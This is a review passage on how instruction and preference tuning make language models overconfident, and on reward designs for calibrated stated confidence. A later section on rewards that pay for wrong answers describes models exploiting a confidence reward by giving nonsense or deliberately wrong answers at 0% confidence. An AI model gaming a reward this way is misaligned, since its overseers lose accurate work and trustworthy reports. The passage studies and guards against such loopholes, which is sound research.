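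When the prompt contained no worked examples, the base models put little probability on any of the letters, because they tended to begin their reply in some other way. Suppose a base model gives the four letters a total probability of 0.20, including 0.14 for B, and is right on 70% of such questions. With a confidence of 0.14, it looks underconfident by 0.56. Renormalising divides 0.14 by 0.20, which gives a confidence of 0.70 and no calibration error. Without renormalising, tuning that only taught this model to reply with a letter would appear to fix its calibration.

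He and colleagues describe this by splitting the probability of a reply $y$ into two factors, where $F$ is the format of the reply:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, F)\; P(F \mid x)$$

The first factor reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer, and the second reflects its uncertainty about the format. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the second factor close to 1 for base models, and their confidence was then well calibrated. An opening bracket before the letter had a similar effect, because the format was already settled when the model chose a letter.

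Tuning changed both factors, although ideally it would change only the format factor, as the worked examples did. Averaged over the seven tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model, and worked examples hardly improved the tuned models' calibration. Vicuna's developers produced it by SFT on conversations that users had shared, without preference tuning. Its overconfidence therefore shows that a model can lose its calibration without training on preferences.

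### Asking tuned models about each option

The letter probabilities might exaggerate the problem if tuning concentrated probability on one option but left the model's judgement intact. To test this, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. It measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The averages below come from the same six pairs of models.

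| Confidence score | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

With the plain prompt, tuning raised ECE for every model on every score. Three quarters of the answers in this test are wrong, so a model that gave every answer a probability of 1 would have an ECE of 0.75. Gemma 3 4B came close to that on P(True), where its ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.655 with the chat template, apparently because it gave almost every option a high probability of being true.

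The chat template had a less consistent effect. It raised the average ECE on all three scores but lowered the P(True) error for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models.

### Answers presented as the model's own

The same paper then varied who appeared to have given the answer. It placed identical answers either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, or in the user's message. On MMLU, the models' average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by 0.158 on P(True), 0.181 on stated percentages and 0.268 on phrases. Calibration was also worse for these answers, and the table shows the increase in ECE.

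| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options, six open models | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| MMLU without options, six open models | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| GSM8K mathematics, six open models | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| TruthfulQA, six open models | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.113 |

The researchers call this ownership bias. They suggest that when an answer appears in a model's own turn, the model treats this as a sign that it had good reason to give that answer. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have produced the opposite result.

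The label fits the multiple-choice test only loosely, because the researchers put every option into the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have picked. One prompt for a stated percentage asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the word "your" may explain some of the difference in results.

Moving the answer to the user's message reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the score, they added up to 198–315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own and 135–243% when they appeared to be the user's. When a model is this overconfident, almost anything that lowers its confidence will improve its ECE, even if the model gets no better at telling right options from wrong ones.

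This result complicates comparisons that use P(True). A base model has no assistant turn. If a study gives the base model a plain prompt and the tuned model a chat transcript, the difference it measures includes ownership bias as well as the effect of training.

### Open factual questions

Free-text questions are closer to how people use these models. The largest comparison, reported by Huang and colleagues in September 2026, covered five pairs of models and 22,267 short factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which was generated from the database Wikidata, and 9,758 came from TriviaQA. The models answered with greedy decoding. The researchers used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence in each answer and sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence. They accepted any name that Wikidata lists for the right answer.

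| Model | Accuracy, before → after tuning | ECE | Errors with confidence of at least 0.95 | Share of answers with confidence of at least 0.95 that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% |
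| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% |

The paper's main result is that tuning multiplied the number of high-confidence errors by 10 to 35. In one example, a tuned Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987 (the capital is Regina). The number rose partly because tuned models give many more answers, both right and wrong, with high confidence. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, allows for this. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, the error rate rose 3 to 10 times. An operator with a 95% threshold would see this increase, which is still serious.

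The fall in accuracy also contributes to the rise in ECE. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 0.553 and an average confidence within 0.018 of that. If the tuned version was overconfident in every bin, as the reliability diagrams suggest, its average confidence was about 0.718, the sum of its accuracy (0.456) and its ECE (0.262). Confidence therefore rose by about 0.165 while accuracy fell by 0.097, so the drop in accuracy accounts for more than a third of the final gap.

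Accuracy may not have fallen. A second table in the paper, which breaks the results down by question set, shows accuracy rising after tuning. Mistral-7B goes from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Over all the questions, accuracy rises from about 36% to 48%, whereas the main table shows a fall from 52% to 42% for the same models and questions.

The two tables also differ in their error counts. For Qwen3-8B, high-confidence errors rise 35-fold in the main table, from 50 to 1,768, the largest increase of the five models. In the breakdown they rise 10-fold, from 92 to 924, which is among the smallest increases. Both tables show ECE rising sharply for every model they cover, by 0.17 to 0.37 in the breakdown, so the direction of the change is much more certain than any individual figure.

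Some of the increase comes from differences in the prompts. The base models received an instruction to give only the name, followed by two worked examples. The tuned models received the instruction in a chat template, without the examples. Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a bare prompt to isolate the effect of the template.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare prompt |
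|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The table counts errors with a confidence of at least 0.95. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the increase, but the counts support this only for Mistral-7B, and narrowly. With the bare prompt, 85% of the increase disappears for Llama 3 8B and about two thirds for Qwen3-8B. The bare prompt also lacks the instruction and worked examples in the base model's prompt. The comparison shows that tuned weights produce more high-confidence errors than base weights even without a chat template, but it cannot accurately measure how much of the increase comes from the weights and how much from the template.

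### What the geometric means can and cannot show

Geometric means can make wordy answers look too certain, but this is less of a concern when the answers are just names. Wrong labels do not explain the result either, since two annotators checked 500 of the high-confidence errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

To test whether the errors were stable, Huang and colleagues sampled ten new replies to questions the models had answered wrongly with high confidence. At a temperature of 0.7, 68% of Mistral-7B's errors and 72% of Qwen3-8B's persisted. A user who asked again would often get the same wrong answer, so semantic confidence would often be too high as well. Agreement among the ten replies barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B), though the test covered only answers with confidence of at least 0.95, which makes separation harder.

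At a temperature of 1, however, agreement among the samples averaged only 53% for Mistral-7B and 58% for Qwen3-8B, which is hard to reconcile with the reported confidences. The reference answers average 4.5 tokens, and an answer of that length with a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 has a sequence probability of about 0.79, so almost four in five new samples should repeat it. Either the tuned models' answers were much longer than the reference answers, or the two sets of figures come from different set-ups. In both cases, a semantic measure at temperature 1 would probably show less overconfidence than the geometric mean does.

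### Which stage of tuning does the damage

Comparisons of released models combine the effects of all the training stages. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, ran the training stages themselves, starting from LLaMA-7B. They measured ECE with ten equal-width bins on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

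SFT caused most of the loss of calibration, and the size of the loss depended heavily on the data. The worst results came from Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies that a GPT model generated from 175 examples. The same amount of data from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, harmed calibration less. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but it got worse with further passes. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the data sets to variety, because Alpaca's replies formed tight clusters when mapped by meaning. This is plausible, but the two data sets can differ in many other ways.

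They then applied RLHF to the model tuned on Alpaca, and three further epochs had no significant effect on ECE. But this was a mild test of preference tuning. The RLHF stage trained only a LoRA adapter, and in their SFT experiments LoRA had kept the damage to calibration small, with ECE often changing by only around 0.001 from one epoch to the next. RLHF also started from a model that SFT had already made overconfident, and GPT-4 rather than people had ranked the responses. The experiment shows that light RLHF need not make an overconfident model worse calibrated. Full RLHF on a well-calibrated model might have a different effect.

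He et al. followed two 7-billion-parameter models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, measuring the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters on MMLU. Confidence rose at each stage, whether or not accuracy did.

The most detailed evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers published the model after each training stage. Huang and colleagues gave all four versions the 22,267 factual questions. Average answer length stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens, so differences in length can't explain the trend.

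| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Right, with confidence of at least 0.95 | Wrong, with confidence of at least 0.95 | Error rate among these answers | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

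The first two columns of figures are shares of all questions. Every stage made the model more confident and its high-confidence answers less reliable. SFT and DPO each raised the error rate among high-confidence answers by about four percentage points, but DPO added the largest number of such errors, 363 of the total increase of 789. The paper gives no ECE for the separate stages. The stages came in a fixed order, so DPO might have had a larger or smaller effect if applied directly to the base model.

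A second series followed Mistral-7B through SFT and then DPO, which produced a model called Zephyr. The number of high-confidence errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and rose to 655 after DPO. SFT lengthened the average answer from about 3 tokens to about 11, and the unpredictable phrasing pulled the geometric means below 0.95, so the drop does not mean that SFT made the model cautious. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT version had slightly more high-confidence errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

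Huang and colleagues try to avoid the problem by looking only at the first token, whose entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70. But Zephyr's answers averaged 30 to 40 tokens, and replies that long often begin with a word such as "The". Low entropy there may mean only that the model tends to start its answers the same way. The Tülu series is therefore much better evidence about facts. The Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, which used semantic confidence and also found the DPO version worst calibrated, supports the view that DPO itself harms calibration.

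### Adding preference tuning under controlled conditions

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of preference tuning is to compare one model before and after it, with the same prompt and no other changes. Huang and colleagues did this with the tuned version of Mistral-7B. They trained it with DPO for one epoch on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, using three values of $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty.

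| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Errors with confidence of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.357 | 1,615 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 47.4% | 0.370 | 1,595 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 47.2% | 0.377 | 1,630 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 46.8% | 0.389 | 1,701 |

ECE rose in every case, and more with a smaller $\beta$, as the derivation of the optimal policy predicts. Because nothing else changed, DPO caused the increase, but the increase is small and about a third of it comes from lower accuracy. It also depended on the data. With 3,000 pairs from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues and a $\beta$ of 0.1, ECE rose only to 0.362. The trial used a model that was already very overconfident, so it may understate DPO's effect on a calibrated one.

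In a longer trial, Huang and colleagues tested their theory that DPO causes overconfidence by widening the margin between preferred and rejected responses without limit. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that caps the margin $m$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\min(\beta m,\, M)\big), \qquad M = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $M_0$ is 3.8. The cap is 3.8 if the reference model is certain and falls to 1.4 if it is completely uncertain. Once $\beta m$ reaches the cap, the pair no longer affects training. The cap is meant to let the model learn firm preferences where it already has knowledge, and to stop training on a pair early where the model would only learn to sound sure.

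| Epoch | DPO: accuracy | DPO: high-confidence errors | DPO: ECE | Capped: accuracy | Capped: high-confidence errors | Capped: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.324 | 47.5% | 1,612 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 | 47.6% | 1,559 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 | 47.6% | 1,480 | 0.363 |

After one epoch the cap made almost no difference, as expected, because ordinary DPO pushes only weakly on the margin by the time $\beta m$ reaches 3.8. After eight epochs, the capped model had 850 (35%) fewer high-confidence errors. Ten passes through 3,000 pairs is a stress test rather than a normal training setup, so the trial shows that the cap guards against overtraining but is weak evidence that unlimited margins explain the overconfidence of released models.

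The cap also looks less effective by ECE than by error counts. The capped model's accuracy did not change, but its ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, so its average confidence must have risen. If both models were overconfident in every bin, average confidence after ten epochs equals accuracy plus ECE, which is 0.839 for both ordinary DPO and the capped version. On this calculation, the cap's lower final ECE came entirely from preserving accuracy.

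After one epoch of ordinary DPO, the ECE is 0.282 in the long trial but 0.377 in the comparison of $\beta$ values, although the training appears to be the same. The trend within each table is therefore probably more reliable than the absolute values.

Overtraining did not seem to erase the information needed for a better confidence score. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a high-confidence answer was right. At layer 24 of 32, the probes had an AUROC of 0.781 before ten epochs of ordinary DPO and 0.786 after. This gives some support to the idea that a tuned model retains information about its own reliability that is no longer reflected in its output probabilities. Extracting that information requires access to the activations and a set of labelled answers.

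### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

If preference tuning spoils calibration by rewarding agreement, rewarding agreement alone should spoil it quickly. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. Each of 3,000 TriviaQA prompts contained a user's wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. The reward was 1 for agreement, −1 for contradiction and 0.2 for anything else, plus up to 0.5 for using words such as "definitely". Training used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO for 750 steps, with LoRA and a KL penalty. As a control, another copy of the model was trained with SFT on the correct answers.

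Sahoo then measured letter probabilities on 1,000 MMLU questions from five subjects, with 11 equal-mass bins.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| SFT on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Reward for agreement | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The increase from 0.097 to 0.103 has a p-value of 0.38, meaning that two equally well-calibrated models would show a difference at least this large 38% of the time. Sahoo describes the result as directional but not significant, and estimates that reliably detecting a change of this size would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. "Collapse" in the title refers to where the trend might lead with more training.

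The trial is weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless, because the model may barely have become sycophantic. Before training, it corrected the user in two of three sampled prompts. GRPO compares four replies to the same prompt. If all four correct the user, each loses the same point, so the model can't learn from the main reward which reply is better.

Another problem is that Sahoo calls the starting checkpoint the base model, but the paper names Qwen3-8B, which Huang and colleagues list as tuned. The pretrained version is Qwen3-8B-Base. The experiment therefore measures what a little extra reward does to a model that has already been through post-training, not the change from base model to assistant.

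Sahoo also tested whether a simple correction could undo the damage. Matrix scaling takes the logarithms of the four letter probabilities, multiplies them by a 4-by-4 matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$ and applies the softmax function:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(W \log p + b)$$

Sahoo's 20-number correction can offset a preference for particular answer letters and so change which option ranks first, whereas temperature scaling only sharpens or softens the distribution. Sahoo fitted the numbers on 200 questions and tested them on the other 800. ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.060 for the starting model and from 0.107 to 0.042 for the model trained to agree, and it reached 0.037 for the SFT control. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

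The paper interprets the difference between 0.042 and 0.037 as an effect of the sycophantic reward that scaling cannot remove. The difference is weak evidence for this, because the starting model had the largest remaining error, and the result for the model trained to agree varied between 0.042 and 0.077 depending on the number of questions used for fitting.

### Tuned models with smaller errors

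Sahoo starts from a tuned model, Qwen3-8B, with an ECE of about 0.10. Huang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.400 for the same checkpoint on open factual questions. The two results don't contradict each other, because the questions, the confidence score and the binning all differ. But estimates of how overconfident Qwen3-8B is can differ by a factor of four depending on these choices.

Other tuned models, such as Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU and GLM4 9B in the HellaSwag results from *Know When You're Wrong*, also have fairly small calibration errors on multiple-choice tests. Overconfidence is common after tuning, but its size varies widely.

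Model size seems to explain less of this variation than model family does. In the six pairs tested on MMLU, the larger model in each family had the lower ECE after tuning, but it also made fewer errors, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Dividing the ECE in the chat template by the error rate adjusts for this. The ratio is 0.54 and 0.53 for the two Llama models, 0.89 and 0.82 for the Qwen3 models, and 1.01 and 0.96 for the Gemma models. It changes little with size within a family but differs widely between families. With only two models per family, this is weak evidence that a developer's training recipe matters more for calibration than the number of parameters.

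## Confidence that models state in words

Companies often hide a model's token probabilities, and most users read only its text, so the confidence the model states in its reply may be the only measure available. Preference tuning can change this stated confidence directly because it is part of the reply. If a reward model gives higher scores to replies that end in "Confidence: 10", training will make that ending more common.

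In an early study, *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked preference-tuned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, to state their confidence alongside their answers to questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. One of the prompts, top-k, asked for several guesses and a probability for each. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities with which the models generated their answers, and it often had only half the ECE. But those probabilities were a weak baseline, and half of a large ECE can still be large. For example, an ECE that fell from 0.30 to 0.15 would still be large.

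### Why later studies found worse calibration

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, compared several confidence scores on TriviaQA, using the tuned version of Llama 3 8B.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, plain prompt | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Stated, after step-by-step reasoning | 0.307 | 0.638 |
| Stated, top-k prompt | 0.161 | 0.667 |
| P(True) | 0.369 | 0.592 |
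| Sequence probability | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |

With the plain prompt, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.346 means that it stated almost full confidence nearly every time. With the top-k prompt, stated confidence had about half the ECE of sequence probability, much as Tian and colleagues found. The prompt's wording can therefore explain much of the conflict. A model that has to name rival answers probably also has to divide its confidence among them. Sequence probability was still much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

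*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Larger models are better calibrated. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and found ECEs between 0.08 and 0.17.

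Those figures are averages over MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, on which the models were right 68% to 81% of the time. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.14 if it is right 81% of the time, and 0.55 if it is right 40% of the time. Lower accuracy may be why GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.515 on the much harder SimpleQA questions.

The worst figures come from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, in which the percentages stated by six tuned models on MMLU had ECEs from 0.41 to 0.71. The study presented each of the four options as the model's own answer and scored all of them, so a model that states 95% for every option would have an ECE of 0.70. If only the answers it picks were scored, the same model would have an ECE of about 0.22 at 73% accuracy. The scoring method can't be the whole explanation, because P(True) had less than half the average error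 on the same options. Preference tuning can't be the whole explanation either, since the base models' stated percentages already had ECEs of 0.17 to 0.52. Pretraining may calibrate the probability a model assigns to an answer, but it gives the model little practice at stating how likely that answer is to be right.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

Preference tuning can still worsen the calibration of stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked two pairs of models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The SFT-only versions used a range of scores, while the versions tuned with RLHF or DPO mostly gave scores near the top.

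To find the cause, they took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a test set for reward models in which one reply in each pair is known to be better. They added a random confidence score to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. In some comparisons, the two replies were identical except for the score, so any preference had to come from the score. In others, they gave the worse reply high confidence and the better reply low confidence to see whether the score could outweigh quality.

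| Model used to score replies | Picks the better reply, no confidence shown | Picks high confidence, identical better replies | Picks high confidence, identical worse replies | Picks the worse reply when it has the high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu 2 7B, tuned with DPO | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

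Both reward models very strongly favor high confidence in worse replies, which is a fault because only good replies deserve a higher reward for it. ArmoRM picked the worse reply 8% of the time when no confidence was shown, and 59% of the time when the worse reply had the higher confidence score. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data seldom contain confidence scores, so ordinary training doesn't teach a reward model that high confidence belongs only with a good answer.

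The DPO model's score comes from its own probabilities and favors high confidence much less strongly, so this mechanism is a less convincing explanation of overconfidence after DPO.

### Two changes to RLHF

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, named after PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. Neither needs an answer key. PPO-M retrains the reward model on replies with high and low confidence attached. If $R$ is the reward, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected replies, and $h$ and $l$ are high and low scores, the loss for each pair is

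$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

The loss falls when the reward model scores chosen replies higher with high stated confidence and rejected replies higher with low stated confidence. After this training, when the Llama 3 reward model compared two versions of a rejected reply that differed only in stated confidence, it scored the high-confidence version higher 38% of the time, down from 94%. It was about as good as before at picking the better reply when no confidence was shown.

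PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses it. The software removes the stated confidence $s$, scores the bare reply to get $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A reply that scores 1.5 and states 90% confidence gets 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.9. A reply that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 if it states 90% and 0.9 if it states 10%.

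They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B from their SFT versions and tested the models' stated confidence on six question sets, with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. The table averages these twelve results.

| Training | Llama: ECE | Llama: accuracy | Mistral: ECE | Mistral: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.387 | 54.9% | 0.369 | 58.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.355 | 59.2% | 0.369 | 59.5% |
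| PPO with requests for confidence, original reward model | 0.403 | 58.8% | 0.373 | 59.6% |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 60.2% | 0.299 | 59.6% |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 59.7% |

These averages don't support the paper's description of ordinary PPO as harming calibration. ECE fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons with SFT, and on Llama it fell on average because accuracy rose. Ordinary PPO is also a weak test of the proposed cause, because its training prompts did not ask for confidence, which left the reward model's bias little opportunity to affect training. The third row is the better test, since a quarter of the single-turn prompts there did ask. Llama's ECE rose to 0.403. Added to its accuracy, this implies an average stated confidence of about 99%, if the model was overconfident throughout. Mistral hardly changed, so the evidence that the bias carries over into the tuned model comes mostly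 from Llama.

PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered ECE without reducing accuracy, and scores on general tests of conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the models remained overconfident by roughly 0.3, and AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. The remedies mainly lowered stated confidence on all answers, and did little to make it lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues later measured ECEs of 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C on TriviaQA, about the same as for a plain prompt with neither remedy.

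Leng and colleagues also added the two terms of the PPO-M loss to DPO. With the same averaging, the ECE of a DPO-tuned Mistral 7B fell from 0.362 to 0.224, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered ECE to 0.283, so more than half of the fall came from the new training data.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

When correct answers are available, training can reward stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and states a confidence $c$. Its expected Brier penalty is

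$$0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2 = (c-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is smallest at $c = 0.7$. A penalty equal to the plain gap between confidence and correctness looks just as reasonable, but its expected value is

$$0.7(1-c) + 0.3c = 0.7 - 0.4c$$

which keeps falling until $c = 1$.

| Stated confidence | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier penalty | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Expected plain gap | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

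A model trained to minimize the absolute gap between its stated confidence and its correctness would learn to state 100% whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 0% otherwise. The adjustment in PPO-C is also linear in confidence. The reward is highest for a stated confidence of 10 when the reply's expected score is above the running average, and for a 0 when it is below. The adjustment can correct a reward model's bias, but it doesn't favor intermediate values such as 7.

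Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the logarithmic rule, which gives a stated confidence $c$ a reward of $\ln c$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong. They clipped the confidence just short of 0 and 1, because the penalty could otherwise be infinite. The model wrote its answer and then its confidence, and training rewarded only the confidence. They report much better calibration on TriviaQA and improvement on tasks outside the training data.

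*ConfTuner* (2025) doesn't use reinforcement learning. The model assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100 that could follow "Confidence:", and fine-tuning applies a Brier penalty to those probabilities. This shifts probability towards the number that matches the model's chance of being right.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A proper scoring rule for stated confidence can safely be the only reward when the answer is already fixed. If training also shapes the answer, the model can avoid any penalty by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Its Brier penalty is then zero, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of at least 0.21.

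Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c = p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence gets 0.

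*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula from a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to announce a confidence threshold and penalise wrong answers according to it. The paper uses the model's stated confidence to determine whether it would answer at each possible threshold, then averages the reward over all thresholds instead of announcing one.

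The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards a model can exploit by giving up accuracy. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They prove that a reward offers no incentive to answer wrongly if and only if

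$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The condition on the slopes makes the true probability the best one to state. The condition at zero requires a right answer stated with 0% confidence to score at least as high as a wrong one. Doubling the Brier penalty violates this condition, because a right answer at 0% then scores 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one scores 0.

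The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards on several data sets. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The researchers removed two passages at random, so some questions lacked the necessary information.

| Reward | Wrong answers pay if the chance of being right is below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
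| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, although the result would have counted as a success by ECE alone. The larger drop on hard questions is what one would expect if the model stopped trying to answer when it was likely to be wrong, and some replies did become "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

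A reward's incentive doesn't always determine how training turns out. On the BigMath set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems, where accuracy was 32% under the correctness reward. On another set, DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. A reward that mixes Brier and logarithmic terms passes the test, but it left accuracy at 33% on the easier DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward. All three models in the study were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters.

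### How well the combined reward works

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B with their reward and, for comparison, with a reward for correctness alone. They computed ECE in ten bins from the confidence the model wrote after its reasoning. "Other sets" are question sets the model was not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
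| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After training for correctness alone on HotpotQA, the model stated full confidence almost every time, so its ECE of 0.37 equaled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50. The combined reward removed nearly all of this calibration error and raised AUROC to 0.69, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

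On unfamiliar questions, the error was about half as large as after ordinary training, but it was still high, at 0.21 and 0.25. The model could also state high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. It seems to learn how reliable it is on the kind of question it was trained on, and only part of this carries over to other kinds.

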